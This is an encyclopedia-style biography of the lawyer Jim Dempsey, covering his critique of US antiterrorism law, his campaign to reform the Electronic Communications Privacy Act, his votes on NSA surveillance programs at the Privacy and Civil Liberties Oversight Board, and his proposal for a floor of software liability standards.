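# Jim Dempsey: a career from civil liberties advocacy to cybersecurity law

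## Who is Jim Dempsey, and what did he argue as a civil liberties advocate?

James X. (Jim) Dempsey is an American lawyer who works on government surveillance, privacy and cybersecurity. He spent ten years as a lawyer for a House of Representatives committee and seventeen at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil liberties and internet policy. He later sat on a federal board that reviews counterterrorism programs, ran a law and technology center at the University of California, Berkeley, and taught and wrote about cybersecurity law. With the law professor David Cole he wrote *Terrorism and the Constitution*, a critique of American antiterrorism law published in three editions between 1999 and 2006.

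Most of the dates below come from *James X. Dempsey*, his biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Details of his earlier posts come from the Federalist Society's *James X. Dempsey* and the reference entry *Dempsey, James X*. Details of his recent posts come from *Jim Dempsey*, a page of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

| Years | Post |
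|---|---|
| 1975, 1979 | Degrees from Yale College and Harvard Law School, then a clerkship with Justice Robert Braucher of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court |
| 1980–1984 | Associate at the law firm Arnold & Porter, Washington |
| 1985–1995 | Assistant counsel, House Judiciary Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights |
| 1995–1997 | Deputy director, Center for National Security Studies; also special counsel to the National Security Archive |
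| 1997–2014 | CDT (executive director 2003–2005) |
| 2012–2017 | Part-time member, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
| 2015–2021 | Executive director, Berkeley Center for Law & Technology |
| Recent years | Lecturer at Berkeley's law school; senior policy advisor at Stanford; managing director of the IAPP Cybersecurity Law Center; part-time judge on the Data Protection Review Court |

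In 1985, Dempsey joined the House subcommittee that oversaw the FBI, where he worked on terrorism, counterintelligence and the wiretapping laws. That year, Congress began to question the FBI about its investigation of Americans who opposed US policy in Central America, a case he later described at length in his book. At CDT he rose from staff counsel to executive director, and in 2005 he opened its San Francisco office. From 2001 to 2007 he also led its Global Internet Policy Initiative, which worked with officials, companies and human rights groups on internet policy in developing and transitional countries.

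### *Terrorism and the Constitution*

Cole taught at Georgetown University and represented immigrants in court. He and Dempsey argued that the FBI had repeatedly investigated people for their politics instead of investigating crimes, that the antiterrorism laws of 1996 and 2001 revived the practice, and that it had not made the country safer.

In the FBI's early days, Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone tried to confine it to criminal cases, but the threats of fascism and communism brought "security" investigations back. The worst of these was COINTELPRO, a secret FBI program to disrupt protest groups. In his *Statement of James X. Dempsey* (2002), Dempsey told members of the House Judiciary Committee that agents broke into offices, tapped phones without warrants, tried to get people fired and harassed Martin Luther King. He added that the program was "essentially worthless" for security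 because it spent millions of dollars on people who were not violent.

After a Senate investigation exposed the abuses, Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 that required the FBI to have some indication of a possible crime before opening even a preliminary inquiry into a domestic group. To go further against a group that sought political change, the FBI needed specific facts pointing to illegal means. A later attorney general loosened that test in 1983. More important for the book's argument, Levi's rule never covered foreign counterintelligence, where a separate and largely classified set of guidelines let the FBI investigate citizens and foreigners alike for lawful activity on behalf of a foreign power.

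That gap made possible the FBI's investigation of CISPES, the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador. In the early 1980s an informant told the FBI that a Salvadoran rebel organization controlled CISPES and that its Dallas chapter was planning terrorism in the United States. The tip was a proper reason to investigate, but agents continued after finding nothing to corroborate it. The investigation spread across the country to CISPES and 178 other groups, and by Dempsey's count the FBI gathered information on 1,330 groups. Most of what it filed concerned speech and marches. Agents received a few allegations of illegal activity, which turned out to be false, but they filed these with the rest and did not follow them up. The FBI then kept the full story from Congress for years.

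The terrorism investigation of CISPES suits the book's purpose better than COINTELPRO because it involved no dirty tricks and could go wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. Agents did not need to show a crime, so they had no reason to stop when the evidence ran out, and they ended up giving no priority to terrorism.

A second case from the 1980s follows the same pattern but also involves immigration law. The "L.A. Eight" were immigrants whom the FBI investigated for supporting the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP). When the FBI found no crime, the government tried to deport them. Cole was their lawyer, so the account is detailed but perhaps also slanted. Chesney's *Civil Liberties and the Terrorism Prevention Paradigm* (2003), a law professor's long review of the book, notes that the book passes very quickly over the PFLP's history of violence.

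Congress did react to CISPES. According to Cassel (2002), in *Anti-Terrorism's Lengthy History and Current Abuses*, it passed a law in 1994 that protected First Amendment activity from FBI investigation, and then repealed it two years later in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. That act, a response to the bombings of the World Trade Center and of the federal building in Oklahoma City, is the book's next subject. Cole and Dempsey had several complaints about it:

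- It made it a crime to give "material support" to any foreign group that the Secretary of State had designated as terrorist. The authors called this guilt by association, because the supporter need not intend to further any violence.
- It revived a Cold War rule that kept members of communist organizations out of the country. Congress had repealed that rule in 1990, and the new version put "terrorist" where the old one had "communist".
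- It let the government deport immigrants largely on secret evidence, which the person concerned could not see and so could not answer.

Chesney calls the theory behind this the adaptive-learning model. Other scholars held that a society learns from its panics, so that each one does less damage than the last. Cole and Dempsey were more pessimistic, arguing that the government learns too and finds new legal forms for practices the country has already repudiated.

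The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, extended the same ideas. It made material support a ground for deportation and let the attorney general detain immigrants by declaring that he suspected them of terrorism. It also widened the use of the secret foreign intelligence court, where the FBI must show probable cause that its target is an agent of a foreign power but need not show a crime. Dempsey lobbied against the bill but did not reject all of it. In a 2012 keynote, *The Path to ECPA Reform*, he defended its roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, and its removal of the "wall" between criminal and intelligence investigators.

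In January 2002 Dempsey criticized Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which had received little attention in the debates. Earlier law let the FBI obtain particular kinds of records if they concerned a suspected foreign agent. Section 215 dropped that condition and covered any "tangible things" the FBI sought for a terrorism investigation. Dempsey warned that the FBI could ask for a credit card company's entire database, or for everyone's records at a library or telephone company. His warning proved well founded in 2013, when the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 became public.

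The book differs from an ordinary civil liberties brief in its claim about security. Dempsey told the committee members that "the surrender of liberty does not necessarily purchase security." He argued that agencies already had more information than they could handle, and that collecting more about innocent people would not help them understand it. The September 11 hijackers had taken no part in the kind of political activity that the FBI traditionally watched. A rule that limits investigators to following evidence of crime protects dissenters and also keeps investigators focused on people who plan violence. The authors therefore wanted all antiterrorism investigations, foreign and domestic, to run under criminal rules, with arrest and trial as the goal.

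The historical cases partly support this argument because they show that political monitoring can waste years of work, but they do not show that every broad power is useless. Nobody was watching the September 11 hijackers, which is evidence of misdirected surveillance but could just as easily be evidence of too little surveillance. Much of the evidence that might settle the question was classified, and Dempsey had no official access to it until he joined the oversight board in 2012.

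The three editions of *Terrorism and the Constitution* reflect changes in the law. The first, in 1999, covered the FBI's history and the 1996 act. The second, in 2002, kept nearly all of that and added a chapter and a longer conclusion on the PATRIOT Act and the detention of Arab and Muslim men after September 11. The third, by Cole, Dempsey and Talanian (2006), adds a chapter on domestic spying, preventive detention, the court challenges to both, and how the PATRIOT Act had worked in practice.

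Chesney's main objection concerns guilt by association. He opens with a group of men from Lackawanna, near Buffalo, who trained with rifles and explosives at an Al Qaeda camp in Afghanistan in the spring of 2001, where Osama bin Laden addressed them. They came home and lived quietly. The FBI watched them and found no sign of a plot, but officials feared there would be no warning, since the September 11 hijackers had given none. The government arrested the men in 2002 and charged them with material support because it had nothing else to charge them with. Chesney thinks the case shows the purpose of such a law. He accepts that the statute could punish mere membership in some circumstances, but finds the book's claim of guilt by association "significantly overstated" in most situations.

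Cole answered in *Terror Financing, Guilt by Association and the Paradigm of Prevention* (2008). He conceded that material support laws require proof of a past wrong, but argued that they define it so broadly that they really punish people for what they might do later, as the Smith Act's ban on membership did in the Cold War. Dempsey had already admitted in 2002 that terrorism poses a "devilish problem", because terrorists act from ideology and the government must find them before they strike. He distinguished people who say they want to kill Americans, whom the FBI can plainly investigate, from people who merely say they support a Palestinian state.

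Lackawanna is a weak test of that line because weapons training goes well beyond association. The argument is stronger for someone who gives money to a designated group's charitable work, which the statute also prohibits. But the Supreme Court sided with the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which Cole argued for the challengers. It held that Congress could forbid even training a designated group in peaceful dispute resolution, though it read the law as not prohibiting membership alone.

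### Email, phones and the Digital Due Process coalition

Dempsey's other long campaign concerned ordinary police work. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) sets the rules for how the government can get communications from the companies that carry them. In 1986, email users downloaded their messages to their own computers, and Congress assumed that anything still on the company's server after six months was abandoned. The government therefore needs a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause, to get a message up to 180 days old. It can get older messages with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve.

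By 2010 people were keeping years of email on Google's servers. In Senate testimony that September, *The Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2010), Dempsey described how the legal protection of a single email changed. A draft on the writer's own computer had full constitutional protection, but the government could get the same draft with a subpoena if it was saved in Gmail. The government needed a warrant to get the email in transit or while it sat unopened in the recipient's inbox. The Justice Department argued that a subpoena was enough once the recipient opened it, although the federal appeals court for the western states had rejected that view. After 180 days a subpoena was enough whether or not the email had been opened. The act set no clear standard for getting a cell phone's location, and federal judges had reached contradictory answers in dozens of opinions.

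Congress had once come close to reform. In 1998 John Ashcroft, then a Republican senator and later the attorney general who championed the PATRIOT Act, introduced a bill to require warrants for stored content and phone tracking. In 2000 the House Judiciary Committee approved a narrower bill by twenty to one. Dempsey said rational discussion became impossible after September 11.

He started again by way of the companies. From 2007 to 2009 CDT chaired a series of meetings of internet firms, advocacy groups and former prosecutors, who began with more than a dozen issues and cut them down to what everyone could accept. The Digital Due Process coalition, which Dempsey coordinated, went public in March 2010 with nine companies and twelve other organizations. Two years later it had 27 and 31. Google, Microsoft and AT&T belonged to it, and so did the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative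 Americans for Tax Reform. They asked Congress for four changes:

1. A warrant for private communications and documents, whatever their age and wherever a provider stores them.
2. A warrant for the location of a phone, past or present.
3. Real review by a judge before the government collects, in real time, data on who is communicating with whom. Under ECPA the judge must approve any request that the government certifies as relevant.
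4. No use of subpoenas to get data on whole classes of people, such as everyone who visited a certain website.

The coalition did not address the intelligence laws that Dempsey's book had attacked, because he thought fear and secrecy had made reasonable debate about them impossible. It also did not challenge the third-party doctrine, the courts' rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. Dempsey had argued against challenging it. In 2012 he admitted that he had assumed the doctrine was unassailable and that the Supreme Court had just surprised him. In *United States v. Jones*, a case about a GPS tracker on a car, no justice accepted the government's broad version of the doctrine.

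The courts also acted before Congress on email. In December 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that ECPA was unconstitutional where it allowed access to stored email without a warrant. Large providers began to insist on warrants everywhere, and by 2012 Dempsey considered the email debate "essentially over". He still wanted Congress to correct the statute and expected it to do so. When he left for Berkeley, he told IAPP he was sorry he would miss the signing in the Rose Garden.

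The Email Privacy Act, which contained the coalition's first demand, has not become law. The House passed it, then passed it again in February 2017, as Reason (2017) reported. The earlier bill had stalled in the Senate, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2017), over amendments that its own supporters would not accept. In 2018 the House put the measure into its defense authorization bill, again without result, and McCutcheon (2024) wrote that a decade of continuous efforts had produced nothing. The Supreme Court met part of the second demand, on location, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for seven days or more of a phone's past movements.

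Dempsey still advocates for changes to surveillance law. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) summarizes his latest proposal, a separate chapter of federal law for phone location data. It would require a warrant for every way the government acquires such data, including purchase from data brokers, which the Fourth Amendment may not cover. Searches for every phone in a given area would need a judge's approval in two stages. The old email rule also remains in federal law. Members of both parties reintroduced the Email Privacy Act in May 2026, with CDT among its supporters. In Rep. Warren Davidson's announcement of the bill (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a co-sponsor, said that only one appeals court decision keeps the government from reading old email without a warrant.

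## How did he judge the NSA's surveillance programs from inside the government?

In August 2012 the Senate confirmed Dempsey to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy. He could now see the classified evidence that *Terrorism and the Constitution* had lacked. In 2014 he voted to find one of the two NSA programs Edward Snowden had disclosed illegal and the other, at its core, lawful and useful.

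### The Board and its members

The 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that the executive branch set up a board to protect civil liberties. The first version was a group of 22 officials who met six times. Congress replaced it with a board inside the White House, then made that board an independent agency in 2007. However, every seat was empty from early 2008 until August 2012. The president nominates five members for six-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Members can read classified documents and publish their conclusions, but they cannot order an agency to stop anything.

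Only the chairman works full-time, so Dempsey kept his job at CDT. His term ran to January 2016, and he left in January 2017. The law lets members stay for up to a year after their terms expire, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

David Medine, the chairman, took office on May 29, 2013. A week later *The Guardian* published the first story based on Snowden's documents, and a week after that thirteen senators asked the Board to investigate. The other members were Patricia Wald, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, and two lawyers who had run the Justice Department's policy office under George W. Bush, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the members read classified court opinions, questioned the agencies and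 watched the NSA demonstrate its system.

### The telephone records program

Under Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the NSA collected the calling records of most Americans. The records included which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. The secret foreign intelligence court (the FISA court) renewed its approval about every ninety days, and the NSA kept the records for five years.

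To search them, an analyst needed a "seed", a number that an NSA supervisor had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group. The system then found every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. The Board calculated that if each number has 75 new contacts, the second round reaches 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000.

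In January 2014 Medine, Wald and Dempsey concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The statute lets the FBI obtain business records that are relevant to an investigation, and the three members found that the program failed to fit it in four ways:

1. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
2. Nobody could call the whole country's calling records "relevant" to an investigation without removing any limit from the word.
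3. The orders made telephone companies hand over new records every day, although the statute covers records that a company already has.
4. The statute lets the FBI obtain records, and these went to the NSA.

The majority also relied on ECPA, which bars telephone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances. Section 215 orders are not among them, as PCLOB noted in a later review. The government's defenders replied that Congress had approved the program by twice extending Section 215 while it was running. The majority did not accept that Congress could endorse a reading of the law that the public could not have known about.

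The three members of the Board's majority raised serious concerns about the program under the First and Fourth Amendments but did not rule on whether it violated them. Some press reports overstated their position, including Techdirt (2014), which wrote that the majority had agreed that the program was unconstitutional. The third-party doctrine, which Dempsey had chosen not to challenge in his ECPA campaign, was an obstacle to such a ruling. The Supreme Court had applied it to the numbers people dial in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The majority doubted that a case about one suspect's telephone could settle the question for a whole country's calls, but it accepted that officials may rely on the doctrine until the Court changes it.

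The majority also examined whether the program worked, which bears on his book's claim that giving up liberty does not necessarily make people safer. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had concretely changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. This is much stronger evidence than the book's historical cases, because the members could check the government's examples against classified files.

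Brand and Cook dissented on the law and on ending the program. Brand thought the government's reading of Section 215 was at least reasonable, and that the Board should leave the question to the courts that were already considering it. She worried about the effect on intelligence officers if a later body declared a program illegal after judges had repeatedly approved it. Cook thought the majority had measured the program's value too narrowly. She argued that a search that finds no American contacts is also useful, because investigators can then turn to something else. Both would have kept the program but tightened its rules, and all five members wanted some limits immediately.

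Cook's point has some merit, but it would justify almost any large database, since every database can produce a negative result. Brand wanted to leave the legal question to the courts, and in May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York also held, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, that Section 215 did not authorize the program. A month later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies.

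It is hard to say how much of this the Board caused. Its members met President Obama on January 8, 2014. Nine days later, before the Board had published anything, he announced that he would end the program in its existing form. But a separate panel he had appointed had already recommended much the same the previous December.

Outside the Board, Dempsey also edited *Bulk Collection* (2017) with Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University. The book is a set of studies of how governments in different countries get systematic access to data held by private companies. The two had begun the research before Snowden's disclosures.

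### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers the content of communications, so it is more intrusive than the telephone records program. But the government has to choose its targets one by one. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (July 2014) describes the steps for doing so.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information on international terrorism. The FISA court approves the certification and the rules for carrying it out, but does not see a list of targets. An NSA analyst then picks a foreigner abroad who is likely to have such information. The analyst does not need probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. The government sends the person's email address or telephone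 number to an American company, which must hand over the communications. In 2013 there were 89,138 targets.

The NSA collected communications in two ways. Under PRISM, internet companies handed over messages to and from a target's address. In "upstream" collection, the companies that run the main communications lines supplied telephone calls and internet traffic as they passed through. This also picked up messages that contained a target's address, even if the target had neither sent nor received them.

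The agencies may not target Americans, but they do collect an American's messages to a target, which is called "incidental" collection. An agency that targets an American by mistake must generally destroy what it collected, but it normally keeps incidental messages until a time limit runs out. NSA rules required analysts to destroy an American's message once they recognized that it was clearly irrelevant, but the Board found that this rarely happened. Nobody read most of the messages when they arrived, and an analyst could seldom be sure that a message would never matter to a colleague. The government could not estimate how many Americans' messages it held.

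All five members nevertheless found the core of the program lawful and valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from it, and it had played a key part in disrupting specific plots. The members found no intentional abuse, but they thought some features, including the unknown volume of Americans' messages and the searches for particular Americans, brought the program close to the limit of what the Fourth Amendment allows. They made ten recommendations for tighter rules and more disclosure.

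CDT, Dempsey's employer, called the report a "tremendous disappointment". The reasoning he endorsed in it was close to the reasoning that had led him to condemn the telephone program. Congress had debated Section 702 in public, and its text described the program's basic structure. Analysts chose individual targets under court-approved rules, and the agencies could point to results. The telephone program had failed on nearly all of these points. CDT's reaction is still understandable, because the Board left the agencies free to search for Americans' messages without a warrant.

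In such a search, called a U.S. person query, an analyst enters an American's name, email address or other identifier and retrieves any matching information the government has already collected under Section 702. In 2013 the NSA approved 198 of these identifiers for searching the content of messages, and the CIA ran about 1,900 content searches. The FBI did not count its searches, but its agents routinely searched databases that could include Section 702 material when they opened an inquiry into any type of crime.

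The whole Board wanted the NSA and CIA to write down facts showing that a search was likely to produce foreign intelligence, though Cook would have exempted searches of addressing data. The members also agreed that the FBI needed some further limits in ordinary criminal cases, but they disagreed on what those should be.

| Members | FBI searches in ordinary criminal cases | NSA and CIA searches |
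|---|---|---|
| Medine and Wald | The FISA court approves each American identifier first, except in emergencies | The same, and the agencies delete whatever is not foreign intelligence |
| Brand and Cook | Agents search freely, but need a supervisor's approval to read the results and senior Justice Department approval to use them | A written statement of facts |
| Dempsey | Some added protection, in a form he left open | A written statement of facts |

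Medine and Wald argued that noticing an American's message while reading a target's mail is different from pulling up everything that American has exchanged with targets over several years. They cited *Riley v. California*, decided a week earlier, in which the Supreme Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone even though the police already had it. Brand and Cook answered that the FBI already held these messages lawfully, so searching them was a small intrusion, and that a search might reveal a link between a criminal case and a foreign threat.

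Dempsey wrote a separate one-paragraph comment. He said it was imperative "not to re-erect the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigators, and that none of the Board's recommendations would do so. He had defended the wall's removal in 2012. But he also wrote that the program was constitutional only with limits on how agencies keep, use and share Americans' communications. He said the right limits might differ between agencies and change over time, and that many arrangements could work. He thought the FBI's use of the material outside national security was "largely, if not entirely, hypothetical", but wanted a rule in place before an emergency required a decision.

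In the comment, Dempsey neither supports nor rejects court approval. The other four members were split evenly, so his vote would have given it a majority of three. His reason for leaving the question open was weak on one point, because it was hard to know how hypothetical the problem was. The Board itself had reported that the FBI did not record which of its searches concerned Americans, and that the FBI's practice was hard to evaluate.

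Later disclosures made the FBI's practice look much worse. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI personnel ran more than 278,000 searches between 2020 and early 2022 that did not meet the legal standard. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign. These violations do not directly refute Dempsey, who had written about the use and sharing of search results, but they support Medine and Wald's view that the search itself needs a check from outside the agency.

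Dempsey returned to the subject in an essay in January 2018, the month Congress renewed Section 702. By then he called U.S. person queries worrying. He proposed tighter targeting and more deletion, which would leave fewer of Americans' communications to search. The Board had found weaknesses in both areas in 2014. Analysts typically justified a target's intelligence value in one brief sentence, and the agencies almost never deleted irrelevant messages. But his proposals don't address who should approve searches of the remaining communications, and there is no sign that he had come to favor a warrant.

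### Section 702 and the Board since he left

In September 2023 a later Board voted three to two for the kind of court approval that Medine and Wald had wanted. The House rejected a warrant requirement in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie. EFF's *Decoding 702* notes that in January 2025 a federal district court ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that searches for Americans' messages ordinarily need a warrant. But the agencies have continued to search without one.

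Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because existing court approvals remain valid until they expire. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) cites lawmakers as saying that the FISA court gave a one-year approval in March. The program has grown since Dempsey reviewed it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly four times the 2013 figure. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters want to renew the law through the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program if Congress waited. Renewal was still undecided in mid-November.

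The Board may not remain independent. President Trump fired its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended that ruling in July. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, as Law360 reported in *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The Board members' case was still before the appeals court in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to protect the Board.

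### The Data Protection Review Court

The 2014 report on Section 702 had put off the question of what privacy rights foreigners should have. Dempsey returned to it in 2023, when the attorney general appointed him to the Data Protection Review Court, a body of eight judges within the Justice Department. The United States created the review court because the EU's highest court had struck down, partly because of American surveillance, two earlier agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to America.

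A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a data protection authority at home, which forwards the complaint to Washington. A civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates it. The court then reviews the officer's decision on request, as CISAC's *James X. Dempsey Appointed Judge of the Data Protection Review Court* describes. Three judges hear each case, a special advocate argues for the complainant's interests, and the intelligence agencies must obey the judges' decision. The complainant never learns whether any surveillance took place. In 2014 the Board had also recommended a special advocate for the FISA court, which normally hears only from the government.

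Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the current data agreement in the EU's General Court. He argued that the Review Court could not be independent because it was based on a presidential order. The General Court rejected his case on September 3, 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2025). According to Mondaq, the judges relied partly on the rule that the government may dismiss members of the Review Court only for cause.

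That rule now looks less secure. Forvis Mazars' *Data Protection Issue 24* asks whether the Review Court's members can be fully independent after *Slaughter*. The decision concerned protections that Congress had enacted, while the Review Court's come from an executive order and regulations that a president could already have withdrawn before *Slaughter*. The Board's troubles add to the problem because, as LeBlanc warned according to Just Security, Europe's trust in the agreement depended heavily on the Board's independent reports.

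Dempsey probably still sits on the Review Court. Its judges serve four-year terms, so his would run into 2027, and IAPP's undated profile lists him as a part-time member.

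## How did he turn to cybersecurity law, and how would he make software makers liable?

In 2015, while he still sat on the oversight board, Dempsey became executive director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT). IAPP reported that Berkeley hired him to maintain the center's strength in intellectual property and privacy and to expand its work on cybersecurity and internet governance. He said at the time that privacy lawyers needed to know more than the rules of one industry, because crises "do not always respect theoretical categories."

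He left BCLT in May 2021 and joined Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *James X. Dempsey Joins the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, he and the program's director, Andrew Grotto, planned a project on "reasonableness" in tort law and in the regulation of digital risks. American law often requires "reasonable" security without saying what that means. In his later proposal on software, Dempsey tries to replace the word, where possible, with something a developer can check.

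He also teaches cybersecurity law to students in Berkeley's LLM (master of laws) program. He wrote the textbook *Cybersecurity Law Fundamentals*, which reached its second edition in 2024, with John Carlin, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division. In August 2025, IAPP listed him as managing director of its Cybersecurity Law Center, which produces research for the association's members. CISAC still listed his Stanford and Berkeley posts in May 2026.

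Since 2020 Dempsey has written regularly for the website *Lawfare* about American cybersecurity rules, which he calls a "patchwork quilt". Pipelines and railroads follow directives that the federal government renews every year. The power grid follows standards that the industry writes and a federal commission approves, while telephone companies have had few binding rules. He complains that many of the rules require a company to have a security plan but do not test whether the plan works. Choi (2024) notes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that Dempsey called in 2022 for rules with "measurable outcomes" and for a federal Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect data on incidents.

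Most of these rules apply to companies that run networks. Those companies depend on software they did not write and cannot fix, so Dempsey turned his attention to the companies that make it.

### Why software makers rarely pay

In 2023 hackers stole data on about 40 million people through MOVEit, a file transfer program made by Progress Software. In early 2024, Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported that Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses and planned to claim on its $15 million cyber-insurance policy.

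A company in that position usually has two protections. Its license disclaims responsibility for flaws, and courts generally enforce the disclaimer. Most states also apply some form of the economic loss rule, which bars people from suing over another's carelessness when they have lost only money. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites a case that went ahead because faulty software made a heart monitor burn a patient's heart. Most software failures cause no physical injury, so their victims can't get around the rule this way.

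In March 2023 the Biden administration released the first White House cybersecurity strategy to call for legislation making software makers liable for security flaws. Nobody proposed liability for every flaw, because perfectly secure software would be unaffordable, if it could be built at all. Dempsey proposed which flaws should count in *Standards for Software Liability* (January 2024) and explained his answer to Stephanie Pell, a *Lawfare* editor, in the podcast *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (2024).

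The debate over software liability was already decades old, and DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveyed 123 articles on it. Dempsey reviewed the bodies of law other writers had proposed and found that each still raised the question "How buggy is too buggy?"

- **Warranty.** Anyone who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit to sell. But sellers can usually cancel the promise with words such as "as is", and software companies mostly license their products instead of selling them. Congress could remove both problems, and a court would still have to decide what makes a program fit to sell.
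- **Negligence.** A developer would pay for failing to take reasonable care. The court would first need to know how much care is reasonable.
- **Product liability.** The court looks at the product and ignores how the maker worked, which Dempsey likes. But it must ask whether the maker passed over a reasonable alternative design and left the product unreasonably dangerous.

Certification has the same gap, because someone has to decide what it requires. Judges could decide that one case at a time, as they once did for cars, but that took decades. Juries also give no reasons. A verdict form records whether the product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the maker owes, so other developers learn very little from it.

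Dempsey rejects existing standards for secure development as the test of liability because they focus on a company's development process and specify little about the resulting software. His main example is the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under it, a developer identifies its own risks, sets its own security requirements and follows whatever coding practices are "appropriate". A company that underestimates the risks can therefore follow the whole framework and still ship dangerous software.

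### The floor

Dempsey looked to building codes and product standards for a better model. An electrical code specifies the grade of copper wire for a given load, and a lawnmower standard requires a control that stops the blade within three seconds. An inspector can check either requirement without judging how carefully anyone worked.

The floor would be a similar list for software. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, keeps a catalog of "weaknesses", the types of error that recur across many products. In early 2024 the catalog had 934 entries. Dempsey would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pick a few dozen, or perhaps a hundred, that it can define precisely and that attackers often exploit. CISA would consult the public but leave enforcement to lawsuits by customers, mainly businesses.

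He gave Pell three examples. One is shipping a product with a default password. Another is path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates file names to reach parts of a system that should be closed. The third is buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more input than its reserved memory can hold and an attacker uses the excess to insert code.

SQL injection was not among those examples but would very likely be on the list. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. The program pastes whatever they type into a database command that retrieves every order with a matching address. An attacker types an address followed by code that means "or where one equals one". That condition is true for every order, so the database returns all of them. Programmers can prevent this by writing the command in advance with a blank for the address, so that the database treats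 anything in the blank as plain text.

Under Dempsey's scheme, the shop could sue the company that wrote the program. The shop would have to prove that the product contained the flaw, that the attacker used it and that the attack cost money. The company could not defend itself by pointing to its disclaimer or by showing that it had trained its programmers well. The MOVEit hackers used a flaw of this type.

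Steven Lipner, who created Microsoft's guide to secure development and now runs an industry nonprofit, thinks Dempsey overestimates how many errors developers can reliably avoid. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) points out that a programmer can understand a type of flaw and still miss an instance of it. For example, path traversal can result from many obscure strings of text. Scanning tools overlook some cases and raise so many false alarms that developers stop trusting them. Jeff Williams, who helped create a well-known list of web security flaws, made a similar objection in a comment that appears in Resilient Cyber's *Software*, writing that every type of flaw ranges "from completely obvious to insanely complex." Lipner accepts that CISA could write a floor covering only the easy cases, such as default passwords that users cannot change, but he thinks software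 that met only that floor could still be "woefully vulnerable".

Lipner's members would face the lawsuits, but his technical point is sound. Dempsey's best reply came a year later in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (2025), which argues that developers need not hunt for each instance if they choose a design that makes the error impossible. Google changed its programming tools so that untrusted text cannot get into a database command, and SQL injection almost disappeared from software built with them, so automatic liability looks fair for this flaw.

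It is harder to justify for buffer overflows, which occur mainly in older programming languages such as C and C++ and which newer languages such as Rust prevent. Google put 1.5 million lines of Rust into a 2022 version of Android and found no memory errors in them. But companies still run enormous amounts of C and C++, and Dempsey accepted in 2025 that rewriting it all was impractical. He now asked whether the developer could have used any "reasonably available" alternative that would have removed the whole class of flaw, and said the answer might depend heavily on context. That is close to the ordinary product liability test. By this reasoning, buffer overflows in old code probably do not belong on the floor, where he had put them in 2024.

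### Flaws above the floor

No list can cover everything that goes wrong in software, as programmers in an informal working group kept telling Dempsey. For flaws not on the list, he would let courts apply the product liability test case by case. Schneier, a security expert who has favored software liability since at least 2003, supports him in *On Software Liabilities*. He notes that courts already sort out car accidents involving several drivers, bad roads and bad weather.

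Dempsey would then add a safe harbor that brings the development process back in as a defense. A developer that had followed a set of good practices would not be liable for a hard-to-find flaw above the floor. The practices would include automated code analysis, tests that feed a program random input to see if it breaks, and a record of where each component came from.

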